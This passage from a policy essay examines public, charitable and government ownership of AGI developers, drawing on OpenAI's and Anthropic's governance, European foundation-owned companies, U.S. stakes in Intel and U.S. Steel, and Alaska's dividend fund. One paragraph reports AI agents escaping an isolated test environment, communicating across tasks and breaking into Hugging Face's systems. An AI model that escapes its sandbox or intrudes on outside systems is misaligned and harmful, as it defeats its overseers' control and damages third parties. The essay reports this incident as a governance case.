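If risk supports public shareholding at all, it supports votes that could stop a dangerous release. A dividend would leave the danger unchanged.

### Power that no private body should hold

The last argument is that owning AGI would bring enormous power over other people, and that nobody should hold such power without answering to them. This would apply even if a company had built its AGI without public knowledge or money. Sanders also makes this argument, warning that a handful of billionaires could determine humanity's future with almost no democratic input.

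AGI could bring this kind of power by replacing employees. Companies today depend on people who can refuse a task or quit, and a company whose AI did most of the work would depend on far fewer of them. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed ranked the centralization of power among the five most severe risks. The premise is weaker if many companies have similar systems, since none could then dictate terms to everyone else.

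The strongest reply is that state ownership concentrates power too. A government already has an army, police and courts, and with AGI it would depend less on the soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order. Under the Sanders bill, seven commissioners would cast half of the votes at every large AI company, which could leave fewer people in control than now.

Nozick defended private property partly because it lets people with new ideas try them without having to persuade any one person or small group, and gives unpopular people other places to work. These benefits depend on having many owners, so a private monopoly on AGI would eliminate them as completely as a government monopoly would.

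The argument from power is the strongest of the four for giving the public some control, but it does not support concentrating that control in one body. It would support dividing votes among several independent bodies, guaranteeing access, or breaking up a monopoly, and it might not require public ownership. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) recommends settings in which AI companies must present their interests as commercial ones that others can challenge on equal terms. A 5% stake without votes would not reduce the company's power, however much money it brought in.

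### Which public

The table shows the remedy that fits each argument best, supposing that the argument succeeds.

| Argument | Remedy it supports | Who has the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's accumulated work | Payments to authors, and some money or access for everyone | Authors and the public in every country |
| Public research money | Taxes, and conditions on future grants | Taxpayers in the countries that paid |
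| Risk without consent | Safety rules, liability and perhaps a veto | Everyone in danger, wherever they live |
| Private power | Votes or other controls, divided among many holders | Everyone under that power, wherever they live |

Shares can carry both money and votes, so someone who accepts several of these arguments might see shares as a convenient way to satisfy them together. But only the argument from research funding gives one nation a stronger claim than others, and it gives Americans that claim only to the extent that they paid for the research.

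In his op-ed, Sanders says that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity" because humanity's knowledge produced it, but he promises payments to the American people without explaining the change. OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund would also pay American citizens. If the $350 billion a year that Sanders hopes to distribute went to everyone in the world, each person would get about $42, instead of $1,000 for each American. For someone living on $3 a day, $42 is two weeks' income, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that one in ten people lives on less than that $3.

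Nozick raised this problem for collective ownership in general, arguing that people who say a region's inhabitants jointly own its minerals must explain why those inhabitants have rights that people elsewhere lack. Locke allowed that a common could belong to a single country or parish, but only because the law there had set it aside. The writing in a training dataset comes from all over the world, and no American law set it aside for Americans.

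Paine thought his principle applied everywhere but wanted each country to have its own fund, and he promised £100 each to a French and an English one. National funds work for land because every country has some, but they would work badly for AGI if nearly all the companies that own it are in the US. Other governments could tax what those companies sell within their borders, but could not make them issue shares as easily as Congress could.

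The best defense of a national fund is practical. Congress answers to American voters, who are more likely to support a law that pays them than one that sends most of the money abroad. A fund that shares AI wealth with 350 million people is also fairer than no fund. This is a reason to accept national payments as a compromise, but it does not give Americans a stronger moral claim to the money than anyone else has.

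A national fund could still set aside part of its income for poorer countries, or Congress could require companies to offer those countries cheap access. Access might provide more benefit per dollar than cash, because serving one more user costs a company far less than building the model. But it would not reach the two billion people who have no internet connection, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's figures.

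## Whether charitable control of a company lasts

A charity that controls an AI company will sometimes have to make decisions that cost the company's staff and investors a lot of money. Its directors need the legal power to make these decisions and the ability to uphold them against opposition. OpenAI's charity had the legal power when it dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within five days.

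### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board then had six members. Investors had no seats on it and no vote on who ran the company. On Friday, November 17, four of the six dismissed Altman and removed him from the board, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from OpenAI the same day.

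Nobody had a legal right to overturn the decision, but staff and investors had other ways to fight it. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. It supplied OpenAI's computers and had a license to its technology, so it could have continued much of the work without the charity. Employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their holdings at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman.

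By late Tuesday OpenAI's board had agreed to take Sam Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him.

The directors could have refused and let the staff leave. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But the same people would then have built the same technology at Microsoft, without a charity in control. A charity's threat to stop a company's work is weak if a competitor will hire the whole staff.

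The board also handled the dismissal badly, giving employees almost no explanation and telling Microsoft only shortly before the announcement. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. Employees might have reacted differently if the directors had shown them evidence of a serious danger, so the episode does not settle what would happen in a safety emergency. But employees now have more to lose, because the 2025 recapitalization turned their capped stakes into ordinary shares, which would lose value if the board slowed the company down.

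### The record since the recapitalization

OpenAI made 20 commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain compared each commitment with the public evidence.

| Assessment | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation appoints the company's directors; its safety committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The Foundation must approve major changes; leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
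| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; giving the Foundation enough staff; a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | Committees of independent directors; a second Foundation-only director; a public annual report |

A rating of "presumed compliant" means little more than that nobody outside OpenAI has seen a breach. Not For Private Gain had campaigned against the original restructuring plan, so it had no obvious reason to judge OpenAI's compliance generously. But outsiders could confirm full compliance with only a quarter of the commitments.

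Two of the commitments came due around late October 2026. OpenAI met one on September 9, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board without joining the company's. That was about six weeks early, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year. The other was to publish the company's first annual report on its progress toward the mission, which OpenAI does not appear to have done by early December.

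#### Nine directors on both boards

Even after Christiano's appointment, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to advance the mission and commercial success together and avoid fragmented governance. The overlap probably makes another public fight less likely. But if the company's board approved a dangerous plan, most of the Foundation directors who could overrule it would have sat on the board that approved it. Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, would need four of those nine to join them for a majority.

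Christiano is a surprising choice if OpenAI wanted directors who would approve everything. Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, says that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The *Report Card* suggests the appointment may have been a public relations move, because it followed an uproar over OpenAI's safety procedures. OpenAI could have appointed a critic to improve its public image, but its reasons matter less than whether the other directors listen to him.

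Many of those directors have business reasons to want the company to grow. Not For Private Gain points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California, when Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo had personal stakes in Cerebras. The contract may have been a good one, but a charity's directors are supposed to have nothing to gain from such deals.

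The overlap also weakens the Foundation's power over the company's directors. Before the deal, Dorff and Whitmer (2025) argued in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that this power would not be enough, because Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation choose profit over purpose even if a nonprofit picked them. The final terms removed that freedom only for safety and security decisions. On everything else, the Foundation's remedy is to dismiss directors it disagrees with, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board and would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves.

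Not For Private Gain's *November update* describes the Foundation's right to dismiss the company's directors as non-exclusive, which suggests that stockholders have some right to dismiss them too. Stockholders could not choose the replacements, but the risk of dismissal would still give directors a reason to avoid displeasing them.

#### What the safety committee has done

The best evidence that charitable control works at OpenAI comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody at the company had resisted.

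The committee has delayed models, but OpenAI has not disclosed which ones, why, or for how long. A two-week delay for extra testing costs a company little. Withholding its most profitable model for a year would be a much harder test of the committee's power, closer to what the directors faced in 2023, and the committee is not known to have tried anything like it.

A security incident in the summer of 2026 also tested the committee's oversight. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Employees had seen earlier signs. In May, they noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with each other, but did not understand what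 it meant. In late June, staff connected suspicious activity to the tests and advised that the tests did not need to stop.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before July. Either its members lacked information they needed, or they had it and let the tests continue or failed to stop them. The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and agents at other companies have also broken into outside systems. But the incident exposes a gap in the committee's design. Its strongest explicit power is to halt a release, and these models caused damage before OpenAI had released them. To catch that kind of problem, the committee would need people who follow the company's daily work.

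The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. As of September, the Foundation had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The company must provide staff and other resources free of charge, so some of its employees may help the committee without any public record of it. If so, the committee would depend on the people it supervises for its information.

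OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation of the incident. The company also promised new safeguards and an update to its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In September the framework still dated from April 2025, so it did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. California's attorney general is also investigating, according to the *Report Card*.

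#### The Foundation's grants

Giving money away has gone more smoothly, though slowly for a charity this rich. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. It chose experienced people to lead its main programs, including Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, for work on protecting society against AI risks, and Jacob Trefethen for health and science. That month it also announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year, and by early December it had committed that much.

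By September the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion, so the $1 billion was about 0.5% of its wealth. US law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5% a year, which would be $10 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so the rule does not apply to it, but the comparison is useful. Not For Private Gain calls the pace odd for an organization whose leaders expect AGI very soon. However, any new charity would find it difficult to spend $10 billion well in its first year, and quick grants could easily be bad.

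The size of the Foundation's stake creates a conflict of interest. If the safety committee delayed a model and OpenAI's value fell by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion, ten times its planned grants for the year. Even a director who cared only about humanity might hesitate, because the money could have paid for medical research. Selling shares would reduce this conflict. Because it holds Class N stock, the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint every director. A stock market listing would make such sales easier, provided the Class N rights survived it.

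### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives a similar power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that it is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which means the trustees manage it to achieve a purpose rather than to enrich particular people. The Trust owns only the special Class T share that elects directors, so it is not, strictly speaking, a charity that owns the company.

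At first the Trust could choose one of Anthropic's five directors, with the number rising to three as time passed or the company raised more money. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the Trust filled four of them. The Trust also has a right to advance notice of some major decisions.

However, one of those four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If the Trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, who included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, Amodei's tie-breaking vote would have decided the matter. The Trust could have filled the seat, but until it did, it lacked a working majority.

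#### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. It described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. It said the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power, but did not publish the percentages. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. The criticism was fair, and the agreement that governs the Trust was still secret in October 2026. loops found nothing in the company's charter that would let stockholders override the Trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the secret agreement.

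Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), prepared for the November listing, states that the Trust can generally remove the directors it elects, and that the founders' special share gives them a majority of the votes for the remaining seats. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which pays nothing and carries votes only on limited matters.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the arrangement protects the Trust from outside investors but not from insiders. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 and got their way by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees would have a formal way to reach the same result. That might prevent a damaging walkout, but a decision that the founders and staff both opposed would probably fail, even if the trustees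 thought it necessary for safety.

Insiders might use this power well. Many joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and some might side with the trustees. But they have a lot of money at stake, with each founder's shares worth about $27 billion at the listing price.

The Trust should become more powerful as the founders leave. Once most of them have left and their special share no longer exists, the board will split into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Stockholders would then elect only some of the directors each year, so even if the Trust had lost its own share by then, an outsider would generally have to win two elections to replace most of the board. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

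It is also unclear whether the trustees would recognize a dangerous decision. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health, and in October 2026 it added the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The Trust once had more AI safety expertise, because Christiano, now at OpenAI's Foundation, was one of its original trustees. However, trustees can hire experts, and independence may matter more than technical skill.

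| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors it chooses | All | A majority |
| Its financial stake in the company | Close to $200 billion | None |
| Who chooses its leaders | Its own board | The trustees |
| Who can remove its power | Only its own board can give it up | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Known uses against the company's wishes | Two formal requests to delay models | None |

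The Foundation has a stronger legal hold on its power than the Trust does, but the people who run it are less independent, because most of them also run the company.

### Foundation-owned companies in Europe

Charities have controlled large companies for more than a century, mostly in northern Europe. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and left his brewery to it. A foundation also controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and weight-loss drugs. A charity owns nearly all of the shares in Bosch, the German engineering company, but gave its votes to a separate body whose members include current and former Bosch managers.

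| Company | Foundation's approximate share of the equity | Foundation's control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novo Nordisk | 28% | About 77% of the votes |
| Carlsberg | 30% | About three-quarters of the votes |
| Bosch | 94% | None |
| OpenAI | 22% | Appoints all the directors |

Economists used to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, because nobody at a foundation profits personally from making managers work harder. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has spent decades testing this. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as other listed companies.

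In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues used Danish company data to compare foundations with other kinds of owner. Foundations kept their companies for longer, and those companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and were more likely to survive.

A third study, Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), bears directly on OpenAI's overlapping boards. It compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies with each other, using data from 2003 to 2008, and found that companies performed better when their leadership was more separate from the foundation's. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a foundation's directors judge a company more objectively, much as an outside owner would, when they do not also run it. The study cannot prove that separation caused the better results, since well-run foundations might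 also be the ones that choose separate boards. But it does not support OpenAI's view that the same people should sit on both boards.

#### Why the results may not carry over

These studies measured profits, growth and survival, and they show that a charity can own a good business for a long time. But an AI developer's charity might have to make the business less profitable for the sake of safety. A brewery's foundation seldom faces that choice. The Carlsberg Foundation exists to fund scientific research, and selling more beer pays for more of it. Selling more AI, however, could conflict with OpenAI's mission.

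The companies in the studies were also not a random sample, because the businesses that founders left to foundations were usually already successful. Denmark has a special law for foundations that own businesses and a government agency that supervises these foundations. The United States has few comparable companies because a 1969 tax law generally stops private foundations from owning more than a fifth of a business.

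The most important difference is probably that Novo Nordisk has paid for most of its growth out of profits from its drugs, while OpenAI still depends on investors' money. But a company can raise outside capital without its foundation losing voting control. Suppose a foundation owns 28 of a company's 100 shares, and its shares carry ten votes each while the others carry one. The foundation casts 280 of 352 votes, or about 80%. The company would have to issue 208 new one-vote shares, roughly tripling its total, before the foundation's share of the votes fell to half. OpenAI's Class N stock protects control even better, because new ordinary shares do not dilute its power at all.

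But a company that needs new money every year has to keep investors willing to provide it, however few votes they have. Even Carlsberg, a rich brewery, has felt this pressure. The Carlsberg Foundation's rules once required it to own more than half of the company's equity. In 2007 it relaxed them to require only a quarter of the equity and a majority of the votes, so that Carlsberg could sell more shares to pay for acquisitions. OpenAI's charity was under much greater pressure to attract investors when it gave up its claim to the profits above the caps. Anthropic looks less exposed for now. It had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, though its computing contracts could use up that money quickly.

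European foundations sometimes use their power forcefully. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation decided that Novo Nordisk was responding too slowly to competition in weight-loss drugs. The company's chair and six other directors left, and the Foundation's chair took over the board. The staff did not threaten to move to a competitor, and even if they had, the company would still have owned its patents and factories. The Foundation was also demanding faster commercial progress, which most shareholders want too, so the case is weak evidence about whether a foundation could make a company slow down.

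OpenAI's employees could defeat its board in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. That may change as AI takes over more of the research and programming. If a company with AGI could keep working after most of its staff had left, a walkout would no longer force a board to back down, and the legal right to appoint directors would matter more. This would make it easier for a charity with independent directors to hold the company to its purpose, but if the charity's directors also ran the company, it would remove one of the few outside checks on them.

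## What happens when a government holds shares

Critics of public shareholding predict that a government will be lenient with companies it partly owns, that politicians will steer the companies or spend the fund's money, and that regular payments will discourage people from working. There is evidence on each prediction, but none comes from a fund like those proposed for AI. The closest American examples are deals the Trump administration has made with companies since January 2025. According to Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, there have been 30, worth $27 billion in total, in industries such as defense, energy and chips. The rights the government got in its deal with Intel are very different from those it got in its deal with U.S. Steel.

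### Intel and U.S. Steel

In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, receiving 433.3 million shares for $8.9 billion, or about $20.50 each. Intel had already won that money in grants, according to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). Under the terms Intel announced, the stake is passive, so the government has no seat on the board and votes with the board on most matters. Court documents described in the same article suggest that the Commerce Department, which pushed for the stake, did not treat the terms as negotiable. The documents come from a lawsuit that an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, brought against the company's board and the department (TechSpot, *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation*, 2026). A judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

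The government's stake in Intel has made money so far, though its value has fluctuated widely. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, calculates that the shares were worth about $61 billion on June 22, 2026, and about $24 billion on November 6, which is still more than two and a half times what the government gave for them.

The U.S. government holds a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which it obtained in 2025 in exchange for letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share pays no dividend, but under most conditions it lets the president stop the company from moving jobs overseas, closing or idling plants, or abandoning planned investments, according to a Bloomberg Law article reprinted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025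 that the administration had used this power to keep a plant in Granite City, Illinois, processing steel after the company had planned to stop.

| | Intel | U.S. Steel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the government holds | About 10% of the shares | One special share |
| What it can decide | Very little | Whether plants close or jobs move abroad |
| What it has gained financially | Shares worth about $24 billion in November 2026, for $8.9 billion | Nothing |

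A gift of a 5% non-voting stake in OpenAI would resemble the government's stake in Intel. The Sanders bill would give the government a much larger stake, along with a say over the kinds of decisions it can influence at U.S. Steel.

### Whether a government goes easy on its own companies

A government that owns part of an AI company has a reason to regulate it leniently, because safety rules that delay a profitable model reduce the value of the public's shares.

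The government already has some of this incentive because it taxes profits. At the federal rate of 21%, it gets $21 of every $100 in taxable profit. A 5% stake in the remaining $79 adds about $4, while a 50% stake adds $39.50 and brings the government's total to more than $60. A small shareholding therefore makes the existing conflict only slightly worse. The tax applies to every company, so it gives the government little reason to prefer one developer to another, but owning shares only in OpenAI would give it a reason to want OpenAI to beat Anthropic.

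Equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove that preference, but the government would still have a reason to protect them from newcomers. American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* warns that companies could use the government's seat on their boards to argue for regulations that keep competitors out, and that the government might favor them when awarding contracts. It also expects private customers to start choosing AI tools for their political benefits. These are predictions about incentives, and the paper does not measure how strong they would be.

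#### What happens when governments regulate themselves

The best measurements come from the regulation of air pollution and drinking water. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private operators that provide the same service under the same federal rules. They examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for state, year, facility characteristics such as size, and the income and ethnic makeup of the surrounding county.

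Public operators broke the rules more often. The researchers' summary for LSE puts the differences in percentages:

- Public power plants and hospitals were 20% more likely to commit high-priority violations of the air rules.
- Public water utilities had 14% more health violations and were 29% more likely to break the rules on testing and reporting.
- When public power plants and hospitals broke the air rules, regulators were 20% less likely to fine them, but only 1% less likely to punish them in some way.
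- Public water utilities that broke the rules were 3% less likely to face formal enforcement.

The 20% difference in serious air violations amounts to only about one percentage point added by public ownership, because only about 5% of all the plants and hospitals were in serious violation in a given year. Except on fines, the evidence that regulators were lenient with public operators is weaker than the evidence that those operators broke the rules.

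Konisky and Teodoro suggest several reasons for the pattern. A private utility can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, but the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to raise the money. A fine on a public hospital takes money from the public the regulator is supposed to protect. Public bodies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, repeatedly lost in court over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, and then Congress exempted the dam.

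An AI company with a public shareholder would have little difficulty raising money, because it would still charge its customers and sell shares. The problem with fines would partly apply. If a regulator fined a company $10 billion and a public fund owned half of it, private owners would bear only $5 billion, so the fine would have to double to hurt them as much as if they owned the whole company. The temptation to grant exemptions would probably apply most, since members of Congress would be voting on rules that affected a payment to every constituent.

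Both researchers studied operators that governments owned outright, mostly local ones, so their results provide little evidence about a company in which the government holds 5%. Konisky also warned against treating the study as a simple case for privatization, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). He suggested that stronger incentives and more help could also improve compliance.

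Some evidence comes from China, where government venture capital funds often receive decision-making rights along with their shares in AI companies. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of Chinese AI firms that received both government and private venture capital, which found that the government invested first in 71% of cases. Private investors may have taken the government's money as a sign that it would support the company, as critics of favoritism would expect. But the government may also have been good at finding promising companies, or more willing to invest early.

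If the court documents give a fair picture, the Commerce Department used its power over Intel to become a shareholder. The usual worry is the reverse, that holding shares will affect how a government uses its power over a company. The department awards grants to chipmakers and controls exports of their chips, so Intel had good reasons not to offend it. An AI developer that needed permission to release a model would be in a similar position to Intel.

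### Whether politicians steer the companies

The golden share lets the president steer U.S. Steel directly, and it was already affecting the company's union negotiations in the summer of 2026. Labor experts interviewed by Bloomberg Law thought it strengthened the United Steelworkers, because the union began the talks with some job protections it would normally have had to win. It might also help the union at a competitor, Cleveland-Cliffs, which was negotiating at the same time and usually settles on similar terms.

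But the golden share does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to non-union plants in the United States, one of the union's main concerns. It also makes the company's plans harder to change if business gets worse, so the company may be more cautious about wages. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, called the share "a wild card" under a president who does not define himself by support for unions.

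Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argues that the share also put President Trump in a difficult position. A president who can stop a plant from closing has to take some of the blame if it closes. A president with the same power over an AI company would face pressure over every large round of layoffs and every model release, probably most of all just before an election.

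#### How Norway and Canada limit interference

Norway's sovereign wealth fund avoids much of this by holding small stakes in a great many companies. 中财网's *全球最大主权财富基金三季度亏损近300亿美元* (2026) reports that it owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The finance ministry picks a broad market index for the fund to follow, and the managers can depart from it only slightly, so a minister cannot easily order them to rescue a favored company.

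The fund also cannot own more than 10% of any company's voting shares, and it invests only outside Norway. The Norwegian government therefore seldom regulates the companies in the fund and has little opportunity to regulate them leniently. An American AI fund could not copy the rule against domestic investment, because it would mostly own American companies.

Even so, the Hoover Institution points out that Norwegian politicians argue about how the fund should vote and which companies it should exclude on ethical grounds. The institution considers Canada's national pension fund the clearest example of a fund protected from politics. An independent process selects its directors for their expertise, and the board, not the government, appoints the managers and decides what to buy. Changing the law behind the fund requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces.

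When the United States created Social Security in the 1930s, some policymakers wanted to invest the program's reserves in company shares and bonds. Business groups and many New Deal supporters feared giving the federal government that much economic power, and Congress limited the reserves to special government bonds.

These safeguards keep the government from using its shares to influence companies. That suits a fund whose only purpose is to earn money, but not the Sanders bill, which is meant to give the public influence over AI companies.

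### Whether politicians spend the fund

Norway's government aims to spend no more than about 3% of its fund each year, roughly the return it expects after inflation. The limit is a political commitment that parliament can relax, and it has lasted partly because most parties support it.

Alaska gives residents a more direct interest in their fund. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) reports that the state received nearly $900 million from oil in the 1970s and that legislators quickly spent it. Voters responded by creating the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income. Since 1982 it has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children.

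For more than three decades, a formula tied the dividend to the fund's average returns over the previous five years. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016 to help pay for the government. Alaska's supreme court upheld the cut the next year, ruling that the dividend needs the legislature's approval like other spending. Legislators have decided the amount every year since.

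| Year | Dividend | Main reason for the amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | $331 | The fund was young and small |
| 2015 | $2,072 | The formula, after good returns |
| 2016 | $1,022 | The governor's cut |
| 2022 | More than $3,200 | High oil prices, which left the state with more to spend |
| 2026 | $1,200 | The legislature's choice, including $200 for energy costs |

Alaska's dividend now depends more on the state's budget than on the fund's earnings. The fund earned a record $8.2 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). That is more than $13,000 for each of the nearly 600,000 people due a payment. *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that the legislature set this year's dividend at $1,000 plus a $200 energy payment. The fund also sent the state $3.8 billion,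 about two-thirds of the money legislators could spend freely.

Alaska's Permanent Fund is worth $91.9 billion. The state constitution prevents legislators from spending its principal, but they can spend its earnings, and they decide how much of the earnings to add to the principal to offset inflation. *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (Alaska News, 2026) reports that they added nothing for the second year in a row. If prices rise by 3% a year, the principal loses almost 6% of its purchasing power over two years without an addition.

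Whether this counts as a raid depends on how the money is used. It pays for schools and other services, and Alaskans have paid no state income tax since 1980. But cutting everyone's dividend by $1,000 takes 5% of the income of someone who earns $20,000 and 0.5% of the income of someone who earns $200,000. For this reason, Keithley (2026) argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* that the cuts make it harder for middle- and lower-income families to pay their bills.

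The Sanders bill would protect its payments no better than Alaska protects its own, since Congress would have to approve them. A fixed right to a payment would be harder to cut, but it would leave Congress less money for the unemployed, who might need far more than $1,000.

### Why oil funds are an imperfect model

DeHaven points out that Norway and Alaska already owned or controlled the resources behind their funds. Oil also cannot move elsewhere if a government demands too much of the profit, but an AI company's researchers and investors can.

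The oil funds also reduce risk, whereas an AI fund would concentrate it. Norway and Alaska exchanged a single volatile product for thousands of investments. Jones and Marinescu cite figures showing that new oil income fell from 12.2% of the Permanent Fund's value in 1982 to 0.6% in 2016. The Jakarta Post's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026) reports that Norway's fund lost 0.5% overall in the third quarter of 2026, losing 3.5% on its bonds but gaining 0.5% on its shares. By contrast, the US government's stake in a single company, Intel, lost about 60% in less than five months.

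#### If AI shares fell by half

The table starts with the $7 trillion fund that Senator Sanders hopes for, which would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $1,000 per American. The table compares a fund that holds shares only in AI companies with one that keeps a fifth of its money in them.

| What happens | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the fall | $7 trillion | $1,000 |
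| Fund holds only AI companies, which fall by 50% | $3.5 trillion | $500 |
| Fund holds a fifth in AI, and its other investments keep their value | $6.3 trillion | $900 |
| Fund holds a fifth in AI, and its other investments fall by 15% | $5.46 trillion | $780 |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because a collapse in AI shares would probably hurt other companies too. The Congressional Research Service compares the current boom with the British railway mania of the 1840s and the internet boom of the 1990s, both of which ended in steep losses.

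After a 50% fall, AI shares would have to double for the fund to recover. Congress might want to keep paying $1,000 in the meantime. That would cost $350 billion a year, or 10% of what was left, and if prices stayed low the fund would be empty in ten years. Congress could instead base payments on the fund's average value over the previous five years. The payment would then fall to $900 in the first year and reach $500 in the fifth, ignoring the effect of the payments on the fund's value. This would give people time to adjust, but the fund would have to pay out 9% of its value in the first year, probably by selling shares at low prices.

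How much the fall hurts people depends on what caused it. If AI turned out to be less useful than investors hoped, fewer workers would lose their jobs to it, so people would need the payment less. But AI shares could also collapse because competition drove down the price of AI while it kept replacing workers. Cheaper AI would help consumers, but people who had lost their wages would see their payment fall when they needed it most.

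### Whether payments make people work less

Alaska's dividend is the best available test of what a permanent payment to everyone does to employment. Jones and Marinescu had to estimate what would have happened without it, and they could not compare Alaskans who received it with Alaskans who did not, because nearly everyone did. They used a method called synthetic control, which builds a comparison from other places:

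1. They took employment data from a monthly national survey, beginning in 1977, five years before the first dividend.
2. They chose a weighted mix of other states that closely matched Alaska's employment, industries, ages and education in those five years. For employment, the mix consisted of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota.
3. They compared Alaska with this "synthetic Alaska" from 1982 to 2014.
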